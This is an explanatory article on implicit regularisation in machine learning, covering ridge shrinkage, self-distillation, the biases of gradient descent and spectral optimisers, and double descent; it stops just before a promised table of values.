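# Implicit regularisation by self-distillation and over-parameterisation

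## Fitting, regularising and refitting: the basic ideas

Implicit regularisation is a preference for some fits over others that comes from a model's training procedure or parametrisation rather than from an added penalty. Researchers use it to explain why neural networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples still predict well on new data, and why a network retrained on its own predictions often improves. Both explanations rely on a small set of mathematical ideas, most of them older than deep learning. Researchers have since used the same ideas to explain a failure in reinforcement learning.

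In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model's outputs come close to the labels in a training set of labelled inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a shopper who has tasted and labelled a batch of mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness whether another mango is good. The training error is the model's error rate on that batch. The test error is its error rate on mangoes kept out of training, and it estimates the error rate on all the mangoes the market might sell. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the error on that whole population.

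Labels usually contain noise. The shopper may have written down the wrong verdict, or two mangoes of identical colour and softness may taste different. A model flexible enough to draw a small loop around every odd mango will overfit, reaching zero training error but misclassifying some new fruit because of the loops. A model too rigid to follow the real boundary will underfit. The standard remedy for overfitting is explicit regularisation, a penalty or constraint that the modeller adds to favour simpler fits. Early stopping is an old example of implicit regularisation, which ends training before the model has had time to fit everything in the labels.

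A model is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. It interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including any noise. According to the textbook view, an over-parameterised model without explicit regularisation should interpolate and then predict badly on new data.

### Two puzzles

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that view by training standard image-recognition networks twice, once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so one might expect training to stall. The main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For the random-label runs, the team turned off explicit regularisation and kept the other training settings the same.

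| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

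All the figures in the table come from runs without explicit regularisation. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the test photographs was at chance level, 10%. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks could also fit the training set when random pixels replaced the photographs. When only a share of the labels was randomised, training error still went to zero and test error rose steadily with that share, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while memorising the rest. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

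The experiment is a problem for the classical explanations because several well-known bounds on the generalisation gap ignore the actual labels. They depend instead on how flexible the class of models is, or on how much the algorithm's output can change when one example changes. Such a bound must also hold for the random-label run, where the gap is about 90 percentage points, so it is too loose to be useful for the true-label run, which used the same network and algorithm. One of these measures, Rademacher complexity, is more or less defined as the ability of a model class to fit random labels, and here it is near its maximum. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d-dimensional inputs. For the CIFAR-10 set-up that is roughly 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

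Explicit regularisation does not fully explain why these networks predict well on new data. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%. The regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing them lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give only 0.1%. The choice of architecture changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than thirty points among networks that all fitted the training set perfectly. Networks that interpolate the training data can evidently predict well or rather poorly, so how well they predict must depend on something else.

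A popular answer is that the training algorithm picks a simple model from the many that interpolate the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this is yet an explanation. Classical theory has theorems connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small generalisation gap. The newer accounts instead define simplicity by properties of the single model that training produces, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem connects these properties to good prediction. Their objection seems fair for deep networks but has less force for linear models, where one can calculate the test error of the chosen model directly, given assumptions about the data.

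The second puzzle is that a student network can outperform a teacher of the same architecture trained on the same data. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) reports this result on image and language tasks. The student learns from the teacher's predictions and receives no task information that the teacher lacked.

### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

Both puzzles have counterparts in linear regression, where the algebra is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the labels are numbers, collected in a list y, and the inputs form a table X with one row per example. A linear model with coefficients β predicts Xβ. Ridge regression chooses the β that minimises

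‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where the first term is the total squared error on the training set and the second is an explicit penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The ridge penalty λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, a formula that hides what the penalty does to the fit.

We can always break the table X into independent patterns across the training examples, called eigendirections. Each has an eigenvalue d that measures how strongly the model can express that pattern. Suppose the shopper's mangoes vary a lot in softness but hardly at all in colour. A small coefficient on softness then produces large differences between predictions, so "softer than average" is a pattern with a large d. The model needs a large coefficient on colour to produce differences of the same size. In general, to produce a pattern of size a in a direction with eigenvalue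 d, the model needs coefficients of squared size a²/d.

Now let z be the size of the labels' component in one eigendirection, and a the size of the fit's component. Because the directions do not interact, ridge regression solves a separate small problem in each of them, which is to minimise

(z − a)² + λa²/d.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a(1 + λ/d) = z, and therefore

a = z · d/(d + λ).

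The fraction d/(d + λ) is the shrinkage factor, the share of the label signal that the fit keeps in that direction. Dividing the squared error by the number of examples also divides d by that number, but the factor keeps the same form.

With λ = 0.1, a direction with d = 1 keeps 1/1.1 = 0.91 of its signal, one with d = 0.1 keeps 0.1/0.2 = 0.50, and one with d = 0.01 keeps only 0.01/0.11 = 0.09. Ridge regression thus shrinks the strong patterns only slightly and suppresses the weak ones.

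The factor shrinks the signal and the noise in the labels alike, so whether shrinking helps depends on where the noise is. Let k be the shrinkage factor, s the true signal in a direction and σ² the variance of the noise there. The expected squared error of the fit at the training inputs is (1 − k)²s² + k²σ², compared with σ² for a fit without shrinkage. In the direction with k = 0.50, shrinking reduces the error whenever s² is less than 3σ². In the direction with k = 0.91, it does so whenever s² is less than about 21σ², though the possible gain is much smaller. Ridge regression uses a single λ for all directions, which works well when the weak directions contain mostly noise. If the true pattern lies in a weak direction, ridge regression shrinks it heavily too.

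Kernel ridge regression extends the same calculation to curved functions. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and the model predicts the label of a new input from its similarities to the training inputs. The penalty is now on the squared size of the whole function, as measured by the kernel. With the usual kernels, rapidly wiggling functions count as larger than smooth ones. The eigendirections and eigenvalues come from the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) writes the solution in this form, with the same factor d/(d + λ) in each direction, but uses c instead of λ for the penalty strength. Kernel regression matters for neural networks because training in very wide ones approximately follows a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

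As λ falls towards zero, every shrinkage factor with d above zero rises to 1, and a kernel model with no zero eigenvalues interpolates. The first puzzle also arises for these models. Zhang and colleagues fitted kernel models with no penalty to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2%, which adding a penalty did not improve. On CIFAR-10, after first passing the images through a network of random filters, they got 17% error without a penalty and 15% with one. Interpolation can therefore be harmless without depth or trained features.

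### Self-distillation, and other methods with the same name

Self-distillation trains a new model, the student, on the predictions of an earlier model, the teacher, with the same architecture and the same training inputs. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, define it with a mixing weight ξ. The student minimises a weighted sum of two errors, with weight 1 − ξ on its distance from the original labels and weight ξ on its distance from the teacher's predictions. For squared error this amounts to fitting a single blended target,

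(1 − ξ) × label + ξ × teacher's prediction.

At ξ = 0 the student fits only the labels, so in ridge regression with the same λ it reproduces the teacher. A neural network at ξ = 0 would start from new random weights and end up somewhat different from its teacher. At ξ = 1 the student fits only the teacher's predictions, which is pure self-distillation. The original fit is round 0, and each refit on a teacher's predictions counts as one more round. If there are several rounds, each student serves as the teacher for the next.

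Practitioners usually keep ξ between 0 and 1, but the definition does not require it. Suppose a label is 1 and the teacher predicts 0.8. With ξ = 0.5, the student's target is 0.9. With ξ = 1.5 it is 0.7, past the teacher's prediction, and with ξ = −0.5 it is 1.1, beyond the label. Values outside the usual range put a negative weight on one of the two errors, so the student could in principle gain by making that error enormous. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, point out that this cannot happen in ridge regression, because the two weights always add up to 1, so the curvature of the student's problem is the same for every ξ and there is still one best fit.

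Distillation began as a way to compress models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network on MNIST that made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels without regularisation, but 74 when it also had to match the class probabilities of the large network, or teacher. The teacher had more units, strong regularisation and training images randomly shifted by a pixel or two, and the smaller network got some of the benefit by matching its probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is no larger than the student.

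The name "self-distillation" is also used for several related methods, and results about one need not carry over to another. In *Be Your Own Teacher* (2019), the teacher and students are sections of one network that train together. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its method, DINO, as self-distillation with no labels. The student is given one crop of an image and trained to match the teacher's output on another, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews recent work in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and scores text that the student has written. Because that teacher has information the student lacks, the second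 puzzle hardly arises.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026), also by Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, is more closely related. It studies students that learn only from a teacher's predictions on fresh, unlabelled inputs. Because the student's table X differs from the teacher's, the eigendirections of the two fits no longer coincide, so the one-direction-at-a-time calculation no longer works.

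### Value functions and bootstrapping

Models also refit to their own outputs in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that bring reward. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards, with rewards multiplied by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step into the future. The correct values aren't available as labels, so many algorithms use a bootstrapped target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the model's own estimate for the next situation. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the model's estimate for the next situation is 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Training towards such a target is called bootstrapping. It resembles self-distillation in that part of the target is an earlier prediction of the same model, but the rewards add new information and the prediction is for a different input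 from the one being fitted. When the model is a neural network, its last hidden layer turns each situation into a list of numbers, the learned features, and the output layer computes the value as a weighted sum of them. The effective rank of the features is the number of directions that carry nearly all of their variation across situations. If it falls very low, the output layer has few independent patterns to combine and can't give different values to situations whose features have become alike.

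## Which solution gradient descent picks, 2017–2026

Many solutions interpolate the training data, and gradient descent converges to one of them. A few lines of algebra are enough to identify that solution for linear regression, and most later results come from attempts to do the same for models closer to real networks.

### Least squares from a zero start

Gradient descent changes the coefficients in steps proportional to the slope of the training error. For squared error, one step is

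β ← β + ηXᵀ(y − Xβ)

where η is the step size and y − Xβ lists the current errors on the training examples. The product Xᵀ(y − Xβ) is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with the errors as weights. Each step therefore adds a combination of the training inputs to β. If β starts at zero, it remains such a combination however long training lasts. With a small enough step size the errors shrink to zero, and β reaches an interpolating solution β*.

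Now take any other interpolating solution and let v be its difference from β*. Both fit the labels exactly, so Xv = 0, which means that v is at right angles to every training input. It is then at right angles to β* too, because β* is a combination of those inputs. Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖β* + v‖² = ‖β*‖² + ‖v‖²

so every other interpolating solution is larger than β*. Nobody asked for small coefficients. They follow from the starting point and from the few directions in which the steps can move. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove the general version, that gradient descent from any start reaches the interpolating solution nearest to that start.

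Ridge regression approaches the same smallest solution as λ falls to zero. Stopping gradient descent early resembles ridge regression with a positive λ. Each step removes a fraction ηd of the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue d, so the shrinkage factor after t steps is 1 − (1 − ηd)ᵗ. With η = 0.5 and 14 steps, directions with d = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 keep over 99.9%, about 51% and about 7% of their signal. The earlier figures for ridge regression with λ = 0.1 were 91%, 50% and 9%.

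A small norm does not guarantee good predictions, because even the interpolating solution with the smallest norm fits the noise, and how much this harms predictions depends on the data.

### The same data with squared weights

Suppose the only training example has input x = (2, 1) and label y = 5. Every β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 5 fits it exactly. Gradient descent from zero can only move along (2, 1), so it stops at β = (2, 1), which has norm 2.24. The solution (2.5, 0) gives the second input zero weight and has norm 2.5.

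Now write each coefficient as a square, β₁ = u₁² and β₂ = u₂², and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ instead. The model can still represent both solutions. With very small steps, the slope of the error with respect to uⱼ contains a factor 2uⱼ, and a change in uⱼ changes βⱼ by another factor 2uⱼ. The result is that βⱼ grows at a rate proportional to xⱼβⱼ, like money earning compound interest. The first coefficient earns twice the interest of the second because its input is twice as large. If both start at ε, then at every later moment

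β₁/ε = (β₂/ε)².

Combining this with 2β₁ + β₂ = 5 gives the end point. For ε = 0.01 it is (2.42, 0.16), and for ε = 0.0001 it is (2.49, 0.016). As ε falls to zero, the end point approaches (2.5, 0).

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut restate an earlier theorem that covers this model with more coefficients and examples. If every coefficient starts at ε, training converges to the non-negative interpolating solution that minimises the sum of βⱼ(log(βⱼ/ε) − 1). When ε is tiny, log(1/ε) is much larger than the other terms, so this quantity is close to log(1/ε) times the sum of the coefficients. Training therefore approaches the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, which tends to be sparse.

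Squares cannot be negative, so theorists usually study βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², with every u and v starting at the same value α. β then starts at zero for any α, but α still changes the answer. In the example, α = 0.1 again gives (2.42, 0.16), α = 1 gives (2.04, 0.92), and α = 10 gives almost exactly (2, 1). Parameters that start at 10 need to move only slightly to fit the label, so the model behaves as if it were linear in them. Very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime behave similarly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the general result that the bias moves from the smallest sum of absolute values to the smallest norm as the starting scale grows.

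The bias depends on the parametrisation as well as the algorithm. With the same steps on the same data, gradient descent found a spread-out solution under one parametrisation and a nearly sparse one under another. Which solution predicts better depends on whether the true pattern uses one input or both.

### Classification and the maximum margin

In classification with labels +1 and −1, the usual training loss for an example is the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the label times the model's output. This loss is positive for every finite m. If the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right, then scaling up that classifier's weights always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit and never reach a final solution. But their direction converges, and the predicted classes depend only on that direction.

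Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Once m, an example's label (±1) times the classifier's output, is large for every example, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e⁻ᵐ. An example with m = 5 therefore counts about 148 times as much as one with m = 10. In the long run, the weights become a weighted sum of the examples nearest the boundary, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier. The gradient also shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so the size of the weights after t steps is only about log t.

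The theorem requires separable data, a step size below a fixed threshold and a loss with an exponential tail. It holds from any starting point, unlike the result for least squares. The classifier has no separate intercept. A constant input can supply one, but the intercept is then treated as another weight in the margin that training maximises, so the boundary differs slightly from the standard maximum-margin one.

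The training loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all data sets the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This slow convergence doesn't necessarily hurt predictions much. Vardi reports a proof by Ohad Shamir that far shorter training already gives a large margin on most of the examples.

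Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data (epochs), to see whether it behaved similarly.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
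| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss, measured on images kept out of training, more than doubled while the network's error rate on those images fell. According to the theory, this happens because larger weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones, whose loss grows like log t. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would therefore have been too soon. The evidence for a slowly improving margin is weaker, since the last 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points. The theorem covers deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer after the hidden units have stopped switching on and off.

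Changing the loss or the optimiser can change the limit. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that losses with heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. They also sped up convergence for the exponential loss to log t/√t by using step sizes that grow as the gradients vanish. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) removed the step-size threshold for logistic loss. Even when constant steps are so large that the loss oscillates, the direction approaches the maximum margin at the 1/log t rate. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional data set. It classified every example correctly but did not approach the maximum-margin boundary.

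### From linear models to networks

The furthest extension to real architectures covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Networks of these units, including those with convolutional layers, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms beyond the first hidden layer.

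Vardi describes the main result, due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky (2020). If gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the logistic loss of a homogeneous network below a certain level, the loss goes to zero and the parameters converge in direction. The limit satisfies the first-order Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising the parameter norm while giving every training example a margin of at least 1.

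This is weaker than the linear theorem, because the best solution meets the KKT conditions but so can others, some of which are not even locally optimal. The margin is also measured relative to the size of the parameters, and how keeping them small affects the learned function depends on the architecture. In fully connected linear networks, it again gives the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. In linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, where each input has its own chain of weights, it favours sparse classifiers.

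Some evidence suggests that the KKT conditions describe trained networks. At a KKT point, the parameters are a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training examples, and Vardi reports that researchers used this fact to reconstruct training data from a trained network. It is less clear whether the margin explains good predictions, because the known bounds linking margin to test error may be too loose at realistic sample sizes. The original theorem does not cover residual networks or transformers, because they have skip connections. Papers from 2025 extend it to some nearly homogeneous networks.

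With squared error, much less is known. For a single ReLU unit trained from zero, the solution that gradient flow reaches cannot be described as minimising a function of the weights, except trivially, by a function that gives every non-zero weight vector the same value. The best known result is that the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible. An exact penalty for ReLU networks in general looks unlikely, since no useful one exists even for a single unit.

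### Matrix factorisation and low rank

Theorists have used matrix completion, the task of filling in a table of numbers from a few known entries, as an intermediate case. The model represents the table as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts both factors to fit the known entries. The factors are full-sized, so the model does not force W to be simple, yet training from small initial values often finds a table of low rank, meaning one built from a few independent patterns. The singular values of W are the strengths of these patterns, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

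Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent initialised near zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This would be the matrix version of the squared-weights result, with singular values in place of coefficients. They proved the conjecture for the case where the measurement matrices commute.

Arora, Cohen, Hu and Luo (2019) instead derived an equation for how each singular value moves during training. Suppose that W is a product of N matrices and that the layers start out balanced, so that each contributes an equal share s^(1/N) to a singular value s. A change in one share affects s through the other N − 1, and the slope that drives the change contains the same N − 1 shares. Adding up the N layers gives

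rate of change of s = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · g

where g measures how strongly the training error pulls towards more of that pattern. With one layer the power of s is zero, and the size of a singular value has no effect on its speed. With two layers the speed is proportional to s, as with the squared weights. Under the same pull, a singular value of 0.1 then grows ten times as fast as one of 0.01, and with three layers about 22 times as fast. The patterns that get ahead early can fit the known entries before the others have left the neighbourhood of zero. The equation explains the tendency to low rank without supposing that training minimises any norm.

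Razin and Cohen (2020) then found a case in which training does not minimise any norm. Their example is a two-by-two table with 1 in the upper right and lower left corners, 0 in the lower right, and an unknown entry w in the upper left. The table's two singular values multiply to 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(w² + 4). The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at w = 0, where both singular values equal 1. At w = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the table is nearly of rank one, although its nuclear norm is about five times as large as at w = 0.

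Gradient flow can approach the second kind of solution. Every completed table has determinant −1. Under the equation above, a singular value cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, as it is for about half of random starts, the product of the upper left and lower right entries always exceeds the product of the other two. The second product approaches 1 while the lower right entry approaches 0, so the upper left entry grows without limit. All the usual norms diverge, and the table gets ever closer to rank one.

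The conjecture is false in general. Vardi credits a later paper with formally refuting it, and with evidence that training from an infinitesimal initialisation matches a procedure that first fits a matrix of the lowest rank and increases the rank only when necessary. This low-rank bias does not extend to networks in general, since gradient flow does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on small data sets.

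### What finite steps and noise add

Most of these results assume gradient flow, whereas real training takes finite steps and usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut studied diagonal linear networks of any depth, the family that includes the squared-weights model. They proved that gradient descent with a moderate constant step size converges to the same solution that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different starting point. The shift in the starting point is at most proportional to the step size. Earlier proofs for deep versions of these networks needed exponentially small steps.

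The shift comes from the finite step size. In the squared-weights model, gradient flow changes log βⱼ at a rate proportional to the gradient. A finite step does the same, apart from a small second-order remainder that always has the same sign. Together, the remainders act as if βⱼ had started closer to zero, by an amount that depends on its gradients during training. Similar results hold for stochastic gradient descent, even with one example per batch. The theorems assume squared error and data that the model can fit exactly, and they don't cover nonlinear units.

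The step size η also limits which minima gradient descent can settle at. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training moves away from the minimum. In a model with two parameters whose product should equal 1, the loss ½(uv − 1)² has curvature u² + v² at its minima, which is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the second. Both minima give the same predictions, so in this case the preference for flat minima only balances the layers. In other models it also changes the learned function. Vardi reports that on some diagonal linear networks large steps lead to the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, while small steps lead to the smallest norm.

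Adding fresh random noise to the labels at every iteration also makes stochastic gradient descent on a diagonal linear network favour sparse solutions, even from a large initialisation, where noise-free training would not.

More parameters and noisier gradients do not always affect predictions, though. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs, trained on a stream of examples that each appear once. Rotating the hidden weights among the units leaves the output unchanged, so there is a continuous family of perfect solutions. Training consistently reaches the solution closest to its random starting point, but all of them make the same predictions. Extra hidden units sped up learning only modestly, mainly because each gave the network another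 chance of starting out roughly aligned with the target.

### Muon and other spectral optimisers

Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become one of the most prominent alternatives to Adam for training large networks. In its idealised form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to 1 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged, so weak patterns in the gradient get steps as large as strong ones. This counteracts gradient descent's tendency to learn larger singular values faster in matrix factorisation. In a two-layer linear model, researchers have found that Muon makes the network learn the patterns more evenly.

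Its long-run solution differs too. On separable data, linear classifiers trained by the full-batch version, spectral gradient descent, maximise the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. Several classifiers can share that maximum margin but make different predictions. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, worked out which one the algorithm reaches in a simple model. Each input is a matrix containing a pattern that reveals the true class, plus a "shortcut" unique to that example, which a classifier can use only to memorise the label. The shortcut is like a single altered pixel in an image. In the dispersed case the pixel may be anywhere, and in the collapsed case it is always in the same column.

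In one simulation with 100 training examples, 45% of the labels were wrong on average. Spectral descent and ordinary gradient descent both fitted all the labels after the first step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral descent went on to classify new examples almost perfectly, while ordinary gradient descent stayed close to chance. With dispersed shortcuts, ordinary gradient descent did better. Collapsed shortcuts add up to a rank-one matrix, so there is only one direction for memorisation when spectral descent equalises the singular values. Dispersed shortcuts fill about 100 directions, and spectral descent gives each of them full strength.

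Braun and colleagues also proved that, in the regimes they compared, a single spectral step fits the corrupted labels and predicts better than the solution that spectral descent approaches in the long run. Early stopping therefore helps here even though the training error is already zero. The analysis shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether memorisation does harm, but because it covers linear classifiers trained with full-batch gradients, it does not predict which optimiser will do better on a transformer.

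### Estimating the bias of a real network

None of these theorems covers a large residual network trained with Adam or Muon on random batches and stopped after a finite time, though the homogeneous-network results come closest. Researchers have separately tested whether such a network needs gradient descent to generalise at all, by choosing networks without using gradients.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias instead of deriving it. The gradient of the training loss is usually not quite zero at the end of training. They assume that the final weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty, which means the penalty's gradient must cancel the loss gradient. They can then choose a family of penalties and fit its strengths by regression. With a ridge penalty, for example, the regression finds the single λ for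 which the penalty's gradient best cancels the loss gradient across all the weights.

In tests where the answer was known, the method recovered the strengths of penalties that the team had added to deep ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also recovered the effect of finite steps that Barrett and Dherin had derived, in which gradient descent closely follows gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of the gradient.

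Early stopping in linear regression was a more revealing test. Theory gives its exact penalty, which for ten coefficients is a symmetric matrix with 55 independent entries. One trained model gives only ten equations, so Rudoler and colleagues combined ten models trained on different data sets and recovered the full matrix. They then fitted a simpler penalty, with ten parameters, to one model. This penalty differed from the theoretical one, but training with it to convergence gave exactly the same weights as stopping early. A penalty can therefore reproduce a trained model without being the one theory predicts.

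The approach also misses some biases. When a model interpolates the training data with squared error, the loss gradient is zero, so the method gives no penalty. It would therefore show no bias at the end point of gradient descent from zero on least squares, even though gradient descent has selected the solution with the smallest norm from infinitely many.

Dropout was the hardest test. It switches off random hidden units during training, and theorists have linked it, in linear models, to a form of ridge penalty. Rudoler and colleagues trained networks of several depths and widths with dropout on MNIST and fitted a single ridge penalty to each. The penalty explained only a small share of the leftover gradient. When they retrained each network with its fitted penalty instead of dropout, the new networks did not match the test performance of the originals.

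## Why models with more parameters than data can still predict, 2018–2025

The minimum-norm solution fits the noise in the training data, and how much this harms its predictions depends on how many spare parameters the model has and how the inputs vary. The first clear evidence came from experiments that trained increasingly large models on the same data, continuing past the size at which the training error reached zero.

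### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted a random Fourier features model to 10,000 MNIST digits. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency, evaluated at the image. Only the weights on the features are trained, so the model is linear in its parameters. When many weightings fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

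As features were added, the test error first fell and then rose, following the textbook U-shape. It peaked at 10,000 features, one for each training image, where the classifier was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again and ended up below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent, and the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly is called the interpolation threshold.

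The norm of the coefficients also peaked at the threshold, where there is essentially one way to fit the data, however large the coefficients have to be. Extra features add more solutions that fit the data exactly, and the smallest norm among them falls. In a toy problem with 10 data points, Belkin and colleagues found a scaled norm of about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model produced a smoother curve.

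Random forests and a network with one hidden layer gave the same pattern. The network was trained on 4,000 images of digits, and its test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This parameter count equals the number of images times the number of classes. That rule is a poor guide for deep networks. It implies that a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, but the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues nearly memorised random ImageNet labels with far fewer.

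In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in modern architectures. They trained residual networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at widths just large enough to fit the training set, then fell as width increased to the standard size. Without added label noise, the CIFAR-10 peak flattened into a plateau, but there was still a peak on CIFAR-100.

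Label noise and data augmentation both moved the peaks in test error towards larger models, so parameter count alone could not explain where the peaks were. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. They hypothesised that increasing this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may raise test error when the two are close.

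The hypothesis has some odd consequences, which the team also observed. Longer training increases the effective complexity, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. More data moves the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was past it may end up at the peak in test error. At some sizes, a translation model trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than one trained on 4,000. The hypothesis is vague, though, because Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to decide what counts as almost no training error (they used 10%) or how wide the region is around the threshold where increasing complexity can raise test error.

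Double descent may also matter less in practice than these experiments suggest. Stopping training at the best moment removed most of the peaks, except in residual networks on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the pattern generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, possibly for this reason.

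### A formula for the peak

For linear regression one can calculate the peak. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, considered n examples with p independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ², and r² is the squared size of the true coefficients. The excess risk is the expected squared error on a new example beyond the noise that no model can predict. As n and p grow with their ratio fixed, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit approaches

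σ²(p/n)/(1 − p/n) for p < n, and

r²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(p/n − 1) for p > n.

The terms with σ² are the variance, the error that comes from fitting noise. To fit noise of variance σ² in a direction with eigenvalue d, the model needs coefficients of squared size about σ²/d. With these inputs, that is also the error it adds to predictions on new examples. When p is close to n, some eigenvalues are almost zero, so the variance becomes very large. Adding more inputs raises the eigenvalues again. For example, with a single training example x, the smallest coefficients that fit a noise value ε have squared size ε²/‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² is about p, ten times as many inputs reduce this error to about a tenth.

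The r² term is the bias, the part of the signal that the fit misses. The fitted coefficients are a combination of the n training inputs, so they can capture only n of the p dimensions in which the true coefficients lie. On average, they miss a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared signal.

Here are the values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The last column uses another formula from Hastie and colleagues, for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

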